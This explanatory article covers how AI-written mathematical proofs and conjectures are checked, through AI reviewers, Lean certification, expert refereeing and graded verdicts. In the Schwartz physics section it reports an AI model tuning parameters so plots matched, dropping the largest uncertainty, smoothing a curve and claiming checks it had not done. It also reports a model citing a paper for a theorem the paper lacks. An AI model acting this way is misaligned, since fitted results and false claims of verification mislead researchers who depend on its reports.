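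A reviewer can catch every wrong proof by rejecting everything, so its catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Nie and colleagues therefore allow each method to reject at most 5% of the correct proofs and compare the share of wrong proofs it rejects:

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify (competition problems) | First Proof (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0% | 54% | 0% |
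| Vote of 16 reviews | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The zeros mean that a single review rejected too many correct proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every proof. All these figures come from gpt-oss-120b, which Nie and colleagues chose because it was weak on such problems. A stronger model might do much better.

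The two rates determine how much an expert has to read. Let p be the share of proofs that are correct, T the share of wrong proofs the reviewer rejects and F the share of correct proofs it rejects. For each correct proof that gets through, the expert reads on average

$$1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1-T}{1-F}$$

proofs. If one proof in 20 is correct, that is 20 proofs without a reviewer. With the research-problem rates above and F = 5%, it is about 14 with voting and nine with OSVerify. So even the better method leaves the expert reading mostly wrong proofs.

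### Eleven preprints and a draft about the Manin constant

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

The second case concerns the Manin constant, a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves, which are curves defined by cubic equations. Yuri Manin conjectured that it is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) prove this in *On The Manin Constant* and describe how they used AI to do it. When their AI agents first reported a solution, the mathematicians noticed that it proved only a weaker statement, that the constant divides the degree of a certain map.

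Once the proof was complete, Chi ran 12 separate checks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none found a mistake. Shurui Liu then ran OSVerify on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which found a false claim in the draft. The claim was that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that contains the rationals. It affected three places in the draft, and OSVerify suggested a repair for them. A further run with GPT-6 Astra found no other mistakes.

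Liu describes a third case, with more serious errors. In a manuscript, Q. Tang used AI to try to prove that two bases in representation theory coincide. OSVerify found a major error in the first version after Codex had reviewed it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

The system's developers, including Liu, report these cases. The cases show that OSVerify can find real errors that other reviews miss, but not how often. A count of confirmed mistakes also leaves out the false alarms that someone had to read and dismiss.

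Asking an AI reviewer to propose a fix for each error it reports helps separate a local slip from a fatal gap. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified in published papers on AI.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

An older benchmark from different researchers, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025), gave much worse results. The best model found 21.1% of the known errors in a set of scientific papers, and only 6.1% of its error reports were correct. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

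The most useful error rates for OSVerify come from a smaller test in the paper by Nie and colleagues, who set the threshold using 100 other correct proofs and then applied it to the Putnam set. The table above shows the best threshold for each test set, chosen after seeing the results, which a real user couldn't do. In the smaller test, OSVerify missed 13 of 58 wrong proofs (22%) and rejected two of 50 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. With only 50 correct proofs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

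What a verdict implies also depends on how likely the proof was to be wrong beforehand. With the rates from this test:

| Chance that the proof is wrong before review | Chance after OSVerify passes it | Chance after OSVerify rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 19% | 95% |
| 90% | 68% | 99% |

A clean review of a routine lemma is quite reassuring, but a claimed proof of a famous problem may still be more likely wrong than right even after a reviewer finds no errors.

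Even the labels that experts give to test proofs can be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that five of the 42 solutions marked as correct were incorrect. One relied on a false claim about cutting a rectangle into smaller rectangles, which an example with three pieces refutes.

An evaluator can measure a reviewer's error rates by giving it correct proofs from the same field, after planting a mistake in some of them. The mistakes should resemble those that AI models make, such as an unchecked hypothesis or a missing case, rather than a changed sign, which is easier to spot. Twenty proofs of each kind give only rough rates, but these are still worth having.

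### Why repeated reviews are not independent evidence

If each review has a 50% chance of catching a given error and 12 reviews are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 4,096. But if every review catches the same half of all errors, the other half remain after 12 reviews. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, and similar models are probably closer to the second case because they learn from similar data and tend to accept the same plausible but wrong steps.

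The voting results of Nie and colleagues show this dependence. When the number of votes increased from 16 to 64, the share of wrong proofs caught stayed at 35.6% on the research problems and fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on the Putnam set. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a particular proof, so if the model nearly always accepts a false step, more votes only confirm that it does.

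Repeating a review helps more with errors that a model catches only sometimes. In the 2025 benchmark, models rarely found the same errors across eight runs. Combining several runs would have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

Reviews using models from two companies missed the mistake in the Manin draft. The review that caught it used an older model but a different procedure, which suggests that changing the reviewer's task can matter more than changing the model. One case can't establish this, because that review may have caught the mistake by chance.

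Reviews are less likely to miss the same errors if each has a different job. One reviewer could look for a counterexample to each lemma, another could check that every cited theorem's hypotheses hold, and a third could try to derive the result without seeing the proof. A program that tests an identity on random numbers is even more independent. No reviewer should see the others' verdicts. The report should say how the reviews differed, because "12 AI reviews found no errors" is usually much weaker evidence than it sounds.

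### What a proof assistant certifies

When Lean's kernel (its trusted core) accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the permitted axioms. This is much stronger evidence than any number of AI reviews. The checker must also confirm that the submission proves the intended statement.

Lean checks the formal proof, not any accompanying prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The wrong factorization gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model instead returned a proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. This confirmed the theorem, even though the submitted argument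 was wrong.

A mathematician who wants to build on an AI-written result can rely on the Lean proof instead of the accompanying paper. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) does this with a result from an internal OpenAI model. It makes a constant in that result explicit, with help from Claude Opus 5.5, and reuses parts of OpenAI's formalization unchanged. The paper specifies which axioms the proof may use, and a second, independent kernel rechecked it. The paper also says which parts Claude wrote and which checks the author chose.

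### Can a model settle the conjecture outright?

Once a conjecture has been stated formally, an AI system can try to settle it without supervision. OEIS Open, which Adamczewski released in August 2026, measures how often this works. It contains 492 conjectures that George Tsoukalas and colleagues had selected from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and formalized with the help of Gemini. A model resolves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean.

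| Test set | Limit per attempt | Model | Resolved | Average cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 492 conjectures | $50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| | | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| Random subset of 100 | $200 | Claude Fable 5 | 44% | – |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | – |
| | | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | – |

The average costs cover only successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures and failed on 345. If every failed attempt used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's time.

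Each tenfold increase in the amount spent per conjecture raised the share resolved by only about ten percentage points. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent made a difference. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so current models would probably do better.

Of the 24 most expensive solutions that Adamczewski lists, 17 are proofs and seven are disproofs. The split may be different among the cheaper ones. One disproof concerns a 2013 conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun about how many terms of the sequence 2ᵏ − k, starting from k = 1, it takes for every remainder on division by n to appear. Sun conjectured that this count is always less than 2(pₙ − 1), where pₙ is the nth prime. In an attempt that cost $56, a model found that this fails at n = 550,172, where the count is at least 17,135,927 but Sun's bound is at most 17,135,926.

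An evaluator shouldn't expect a 30% success rate on every conjecture, because most of those tested have probably received little attention. Tsoukalas and colleagues left out famous problems, and for nearly half of the conjectures they included, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. But a minor AI-written conjecture about whole numbers may be quite similar to the ones they tested, so a $50 attempt is worth making before anyone spends days gathering numerical evidence.

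### When the formal statement is wrong

A misformalization is a formal statement that differs from the claim its author meant. It can result from a small technical choice. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 5 equals 0. If someone uses them to formalize "a is always at least b" as "a − b is at least 0", the statement is true for any a and b, and a model can prove it immediately.

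According to Adamczewski, integer sequences carry a relatively low risk because their conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so a reader can check the statement directly. A conjecture in algebraic geometry, by contrast, may depend on a long chain of definitions in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and misunderstanding any of them could change its meaning.

Even conjectures about sequences may be misformalized. A human reviewer found no misformalizations among the 44 conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues' own system resolved, but that result alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. Adamczewski did not repeat the review for the newly resolved conjectures and thinks some of the formal statements are probably wrong. Misformalized statements are also likely to be easier to resolve, which would inflate the scores. He rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's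 solutions with a second checking program, which rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that the first program had run out of resources to check, which brought the total to 144.

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project publishes these and other formal statements in an open repository. Anyone can inspect a statement and propose a correction, and contributors can add small test theorems to check that a definition behaves as intended. Research groups can use a public statement instead of each writing their own version and repeating the same mistakes, but an unnoticed error affects everyone who uses the statement.

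An evaluator can run similar tests on a new formal statement. One is to prove in Lean that some object satisfies all the hypotheses, since a claim about objects that don't exist is trivially true. Another is to check known cases, including a slightly stronger claim that is known to be false. The evaluator can also ask someone who hasn't seen the original to translate the formal statement back into English, looking up every definition. If a model then proves a supposedly difficult conjecture within minutes, it's worth rereading the statement before accepting the proof.

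### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force led to two disagreements. According to Quanta Magazine, the check in the proof assistant Lean gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

One disagreement is whether OpenAI answered the question mathematicians care about. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that it established statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem but would not claim the prize. Scientific American explains that the official wording includes the outside force. But most experts leave it out because they had assumed it did not affect whether a breakdown occurs. A formal statement could therefore match the official text exactly and still miss the question most experts had in mind.

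The other disagreement is about the link between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object that it proves different lemmas by different arguments, so it doesn't verify the proof in the paper. Liu cites them but instead describes the dispute as being about whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

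In one lemma, for example, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof bounds the effect of pressure by a different method and gets an estimate that doesn't imply the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's versions are false, but the Lean certificate doesn't support them.

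They also show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This limits any method that must work for every possible text, but it doesn't prevent a person from checking one particular statement. It is still a good reason not to treat automatic translation as part of what Lean has verified.

### What to formalize

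If Mathlib already contains the necessary definitions, it is natural to start by formalizing only the statement. Writing it in Lean forces mathematicians to specify the quantifiers and decide how to handle trivial cases, and AI provers can then try to prove either the conjecture or its negation. Fixing the statement beforehand also prevents a mistake like the early one with the Manin constant, because Lean will not accept a proof of a weaker claim as a proof of the stronger one.

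A single lemma is worth formalizing when the conclusion depends on it and it makes sense without the rest of the argument. The weighted-average identity behind the gluon formula is a good candidate because it involves only finite sums of real numbers. A Lean proof would remove doubt about the step that is hardest to follow, but not about the physics that leads to the recursion. If every lemma depends on dozens of new definitions, an expert's time is probably better spent reading the argument.

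Formalizing the whole proof makes most sense when other work will rely on the result, or when the argument is too long for anyone to read. It no longer has to take years; The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra formalized and checked the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, though few evaluators have OpenAI's computing resources. People still have to read the final statement and all the definitions it uses, but these may take up only a few pages of a formalization that runs to hundreds of thousands of lines.

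Reviewers should also check which parts of a proof have not been formalized. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. According to Liu, they had not yet released the numerical part, so outsiders could not check the complete argument.

When the missing part is an assumption from physics, the formal theorem can include it as a hypothesis. For the jamming exponents, the theorem could be that if the 2014 solution exists and has the expected form, then a + b = 1. Lean could check every later step, and readers could see from the theorem's statement that Lean had not proved the assumption about the 2014 solution.

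## What expert review costs and what only experts can judge

A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from an assumption, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether the assumption is reasonable and the conclusion is worth having. Accounts of expert review measure it in hours of work, days from start to finish, money and number of reviewers. It helps to keep these measures separate, because a proof that a model writes in under an hour for about $12 can take two or three specialists half a day or more each to check.

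### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes its second round, which ended in June 2026. Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each from a different area and with a human proof of at most eight pages. Several strong models failed to solve any of them in half-hour trials beforehand.

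The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls public models many times and combines the results.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the solutions. They received some research funding for the work and didn't know which system had written what. Two or three of them read each solution, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts:

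- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** a competent mathematician could fix the errors, and nobody would need to check the fix.
- **Major revisions:** the approach may work, but a flaw in it needs significant work.
- **Reject:** it isn't clear that anyone could rescue the approach.

| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Computing cost | Running time |
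|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| B: Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 | 5.8 hours |
| D: Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

System A has only nine verdicts because a technical fault left it without an answer to one problem. Faults also corrupted part of system D's run. System C's running time is the total for nine problems done one after another, while the harnesses worked on all the problems at once.

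If the top two grades count as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Computing cost $23 per pass for ChatGPT, $531 for ProofCouncil and $960 for the UCLA harness. The more expensive ProofCouncil did solve two problems that ChatGPT failed.

Thirty people attended for two days, which is at most 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution. Each solution had two or three readers, so one reading took roughly half to three quarters of a day. These figures count attendance, and the actual reading may have taken less time. But they leave out the editors' time and an earlier round in which one expert refereed each human solution.

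Nearly correct solutions probably take the most effort to review. One solution about operator algebras needed major revisions, and a referee estimated that an expert would take between two days and a week to rewrite it. Another solution relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. Some of the rejected solutions took less effort to judge because the system had marked its own answer as incomplete.

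The referees often found solutions that worked out routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest step. In a problem about a heat equation with random noise, ChatGPT's solution singled out one property as the key point, but the result it cited for that property holds only almost everywhere, and the argument needed it everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. In a geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. A reader with limited time should therefore start with the step with the least explanation and the most citations.

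First Proof's first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Anyone could try the problems for a week, and mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, AI systems collectively solved at least six problems, but the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also couldn't always tell how much people had helped the AI systems. Experts disagreed about one solution, and no referee process existed to settle the matter. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

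### One physicist and 110 drafts

First Proof measures what it takes to judge a finished answer. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, has described supervising a calculation as it developed, in his work with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. The usual approximations fail near one value of the C-parameter, and the goal was a prediction that works there.

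Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and gave Claude only text prompts. He didn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations. The work took two weeks, 110 drafts, 36 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and more than 40 hours of computing on his own machine. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

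Checking took most of the two weeks. Claude's first pass through the theoretical work took about two and a half hours, and by the end of the third day there was a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots. Schwartz then read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In one plot, Claude had dropped the largest source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and then smoothed the curve. The correct plot in the published paper looks much like the false one.

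The most serious error was in the formula that the whole paper rests on, which splits the prediction into separate factors for different kinds of radiation. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem, but only a two-sentence prompt to get it corrected.

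Asking Claude to check its own work didn't replace this reading, because Claude sometimes reported that it had verified a result when it hadn't. One supposed verification contained coefficients that were not in the paper. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among all three was usually a good sign, but he found a few cases where they had all missed the same terms.

Claude also didn't identify the tests a specialist would apply, such as whether the result reduces to a known one in a simpler limit. Once Schwartz named a test, Claude could run it in about five minutes, and each test exposed mistakes. An evaluator without Schwartz's background could save a lot of expert time by asking a specialist for a list of standard tests and having a model run them before anyone reads the derivation.

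This is a single case, and the supervisor already knew roughly what the answer should look like. Later models may make fewer of these errors. But the case shows that a derivation and its plots can look finished long before they are correct.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

At Google DeepMind, a research agent called Aletheia, built on Gemini, attempted all 700 of the Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open. It ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many answers survived each stage:

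| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

Most of the mathematicians who first read the answers were not specialists in the relevant areas. They worked quickly, accepting some mistakes, and left 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts. The paper credits 18 people with mathematical contributions.

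Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were worthless because they solved a problem Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Usually Aletheia had picked a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term. In other cases the database had left something out, or Erdős's own wording was at fault. For problem 75, the database had accurately copied a nontrivial question from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia solved it correctly. Outside experts then pointed out that the paper had misstated the problem.

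Of the remaining 13, nine already had a solution (eight in an earlier version of the count), which Aletheia had either found or rediscovered. The team once counted nine apparently new solutions, but that number fell as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and published the results. None was removed because of a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues write that searching for earlier solutions and for the intended meaning was the longest and hardest part of the project, so anyone planning similar work would need to allow time for this as well as for checking proofs.

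They think that none of the four new solutions amounts to a research paper on its own, and that some are at the level of student exercises. These problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

The paper follows the mathematician Terence Tao's advice to give failures prominence alongside successes. Claims that AI speeds up mathematics usually rest on the cases where it worked and leave out the hours people spend on wrong answers and on looking for earlier solutions. An evaluator who reports only a confirmed conjecture also leaves out those hours.

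### Where experts disagree

The Erdős team could not agree on one of its best results. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, which justified an important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this as standard enough, but the fifth marked the solution wrong because the step wasn't rigorous. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a solution from a different run.

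The people in that dispute disagreed about how much of a proof a writer may leave to the reader, which depends on what specialists in the area know. Nobody thought the conclusion was false. The referees for First Proof's second batch faced similar borderline cases. For one solution in computability theory, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". The referees of the solution with the unproved "fact" debated whether it needed major revisions or should fail. A single grade doesn't show such differences, so an evaluator should keep the individual reports as well as the verdict.

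Experts agree more easily on narrower questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALTCS*, collected 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science with the help of five experts. Where the experts cross-checked each other's work, they agreed 86% of the time on a short summary of the main result, 90% on its full statement and 93% on the formal proof. These figures measure agreement on what a published theorem says. Experts probably agree less often on whether a new claim is interesting, since they can't settle that by going back to the paper.

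The same project compared experts with an AI grader, Qwen3.8-Max, on a sample of answers. The grader's scores were higher than the experts' by an average of 4.4% for theorem statements and 8.1% for proofs in ordinary language, but it ranked all eight tested models in the same order. Such a grader may be good enough to choose between two systems, but its scores are a little too high to decide whether a borderline argument is acceptable.

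### Novelty, significance and fit

Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI can produce claims that experts consider new and valuable. Their test is the closest available evidence on AI-written conjectures. In their system, one agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a claim, a second wrote it in Lean, and a third discarded it if it didn't seem novel enough. This produced 64 claims. Human experts first removed those that were already known. Two of them then independently judged whether each remaining observation was new enough and could be useful to the field. Six claims passed both this screening and the later proof check.

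Most of the failures came at expert review rather than at proof. GPT-5.6 Sol could prove about 27% of the theorems in the collection, and its success rate on claims the experts had approved was substantially higher. If six proofs represent more than 27% of the approved claims, the experts approved at most about 22 of the 64 and rejected at least about two thirds of the claims that an AI judge had already accepted as novel.

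Judging whether a result is new depends partly on knowing where to look. The answer to Erdős problem 1089 appeared as a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved it. A model may also reproduce something from its training data without knowing the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". In First Proof, one solution to a geometry problem followed a published paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, and used the same labels without citing the paper. The referees thought a journal would probably reject such a solution immediately if a person had submitted it.

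First Proof still gave this solution "minor revisions", because its rules put any correct and comprehensible solution in at least that category, even if the citations are poor. Referees flagged missing or wrong citations in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed. A passing grade is therefore weak evidence of originality, and an evaluator who wants to assess that has to ask the referee about it separately.

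Significance also needs its own scale. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with five levels: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough. Three of Aletheia's four new Erdős solutions are at the lowest level, and the fourth, to problem 1051, is one level higher. A separate scale records how much of the work AI did, so that a result that is impressive for a machine isn't mistaken for one that is important to mathematics.

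How well a result fits its field is harder to score. One First Proof problem asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a family of objects that they count. Three systems gave different correct answers. The referees found one slightly unnatural because it paired a permutation with a partition that had no real connection to it. They liked another best, but thought it more contrived than the human answer. All of these formulas would pass any numerical test. The preference matters because a natural interpretation is more likely to suggest a proof or a generalisation.

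An expert may also see a connection that makes a result more valuable. Another problem was to find the probabilities p for which a weighted sum of random yes-or-no outcomes, each "yes" with probability p, reaches its average with probability at least p. ProofCouncil proved this for an apparently new family of values, but it did not identify its main tool as an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a problem from the 1980s. Known partial results on that conjecture would have settled the question for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The human authors considered this connection the main novelty of their own solution.

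People who pose a question may also struggle to judge an answer that uses an unfamiliar method. The mathematicians who defined some constants in arithmetic geometry had replaced their own proof of a special case with an AI's. Aletheia later found a general formula for the constants using algebraic combinatorics, which those mathematicians didn't know well. When a result crosses fields, an evaluator may need one expert for the method and another for the question.

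### The 722 manuscripts

The work that expert review takes became a public issue on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them within 24 hours. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. So a reader who finds a mistake in one paper of a large release should next check the papers that cite it.

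OpenAI said that 300 of the main results had proofs in Lean. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) puts this at about 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained. The share of problems with a Lean proof may be higher, because a problem can have several manuscripts. Few people could have read much of the collection in two days, so the three withdrawals and more than a dozen revisions by 8 October are a minimum and shouldn't be read as an error rate.

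More than three dozen mathematicians described the release in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that some who advise OpenAI called it "the beginning, not the completion".

OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). For 372 results, that is about 1,100 hours of machine time. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take one person about 1,100 working days, or around five years, and more if the manuscripts are longer than First Proof's solutions.

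### Does machine checking relieve the pressure?

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argue that such output exhausts human attention. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis made a related argument about proofs that computer programs are correct. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read it, explain it to one another and use it. They doubted that anyone would do this for the long, tedious proofs that verifying a program requires.

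If they are right, a poor manuscript does more harm than wasting a reader's time. Specialists who have read several bad manuscripts may stop reading new ones, including the good ones. Large numbers of correct but unimportant results could have the same effect.

People don't have to check everything. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the tokens needed to solve the ten open problems it announced in August would cost roughly $2,000. Each solution has a Lean certificate, so nobody has to check it for logical gaps. When proofs have no certificate, AI reviewers such as OSVerify can filter out many of the wrong ones before an expert sees them.

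The two expert-graded projects suggest how much work a proof checker could save. A perfect one would have removed the 19 rejected solutions in First Proof and the three that needed major revisions, leaving the referees only 17 of the 39 to read. In the Erdős project, it would have removed 137 of the 200 graded answers, raising the share that correctly answered the intended problem from 6.5% to 21%. But the slowest part of that project was finding earlier solutions and working out what Erdős had meant, and Feng and colleagues note that formal verification can't help with either.

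Sorting by AI also saves time. Aletheia's verifier reduced 700 attempts to 212 before any person read them. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, the agent answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. A system that can report failure takes far less work to supervise than one that always reports success. Nobody knows how many good answers it discards, but reading a small random sample of the discarded ones would give an estimate.

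The reply is therefore strong on whether a proof works, and it should get stronger, since the models behind all these figures are already old. It is much weaker on novelty and significance, where DeMillo and Lipton's worry seems justified. When correct proofs become easier to produce, more of them need an expert to judge whether they matter, so machine checking could even increase the demand for expert judgment.

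In a post in September 2026, Tao discussed technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and make later work harder. In mathematics, a theorem that Lean accepts but nobody understands could be such a debt. Others can safely use it but may not know how to adapt it when they need a slightly different version. The debt grows if further AI-written results build on it, because anyone who wants to understand one of them has to work through all the others first.

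### When there is no proof to referee

Most of this evidence is about proofs and calculations, and only some of it applies to a conjecture that has no proof. The pass rates from First Proof don't apply, because they measure how often an argument was complete. The time per solution doesn't apply either, because an expert can read a one-paragraph conjecture in minutes and may recognise it at once, but could also spend weeks on it without learning whether it is true.

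Experts reviewing a conjecture still have to search for earlier work and work out the intended meaning, just as they do for a proof. These tasks may even take a larger share of their time, since there is no proof to read. Schwartz's experience also applies when a conjecture comes with a heuristic derivation, because that is the same kind of calculation. A wrong formula near the start will look just as natural, and a plot that agrees with it is weak evidence if the same model could have adjusted the plot.

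Low yields are also likely to carry over. In the computer science study, six out of 64 survived. Moskowitz reports that a colleague of Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers, used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one was really good. The second example is an anecdote, but both suggest that an expert who reads an unfiltered list will find most of it not worth pursuing. First Proof's organisers said in June that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI produces interesting conjectures.

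Experts can also tell when a modest-looking claim is a hard open problem. In the First Proof question about weighted sums, ChatGPT used a lemma that it presented as known. The referees pointed out that a slightly weaker form of the lemma would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably very hard. Someone testing the lemma numerically might have found no counterexample and called it well supported. The specialists could also tell that a short proof was unlikely.

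It is therefore better to ask an expert a few narrow questions than to ask for a general opinion:

- Do you know this statement, or a stronger one, under another name?
- Which case would you try first if you wanted to refute it?
- Does it imply, or follow from, a problem that people already work on?
- Which step of the supporting argument would you distrust?
- What could you do with it if it were true?

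The expert should have the exact statement and the results of the earlier checks, including the failed ones. The last question is best put to at least two people who haven't discussed it, as in the computer science study. If they disagree, the report should give both answers with their reasons.

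## Combining the checks into a graded verdict

A graded verdict shows how far the checks have tested each part of a conjecture. An evaluator may finish the checks with a good numerical match, an argument with a gap in it, and two experts who disagree about whether the result matters. Calling the conjecture "right", "wrong" or "promising" would leave out most of this information.

### A form with seven entries

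| Entry | Result to record | Method to record | What often remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The exact wording, with a version number | Who compared it with the intended claim | Conventions that the author left unsaid |
| Cases tested | The range passed and the closest case to a failure, or a counterexample | Exhaustive, random or directed search | Larger cases, where a failure may be more likely |
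| Numerical agreement | Matching digits beyond those that the size of the search explains | How each number was computed, and how many formulas anyone tried | Assumptions that both computations share |
| Simulation | The estimate, its standard error and the prediction | System sizes, sample size and extrapolation | Finite-size effects, and misreadings shared with the derivation |
| Argument | The status of each step: proved, cited, computed or assumed | Who or what checked each step | Steps that nobody has read |
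| Novelty | The closest earlier result | Where and under which names someone searched | Unpublished work and other fields |
| Significance | Each expert's answer, for a stated purpose | Who answered, and what they had seen | Uses outside the experts' field |

If nobody ran a check, its entry should say "not done", so that a reader doesn't mistake a blank for a pass.

Readers need the method as well as the result, but the method is often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to repeat a run, and only 38% reported any method of checking novelty. *From Solvers to Research* points out that "reproducible" can mean that others can recheck the released formal proof, rerun the AI workflow, or reconstruct the argument for themselves, so the form should specify which meaning applies.

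The statement needs a version number because a result about one wording may not apply to the next. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that records what each conjecture relies on and rechecks that support whenever the conjecture changes. On one optimization problem, a human grader gave the full system 6 out of 7, but only 2 with rechecking switched off. This was only one problem, but it is also easy to carry an old result over to a new wording when working on paper.

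### What a single score hides

Miao and colleagues graded attempts at six open problems on a scale from 0 to 7. Both the AI grader and the human grader gave two of the attempts a 2. One restated a known result, while the other derived a conditional result but included invalid refutations. The score alone doesn't show that the first needs a new idea and the second needs its errors removed, so the paper lists the conclusion and the main gap next to each score.

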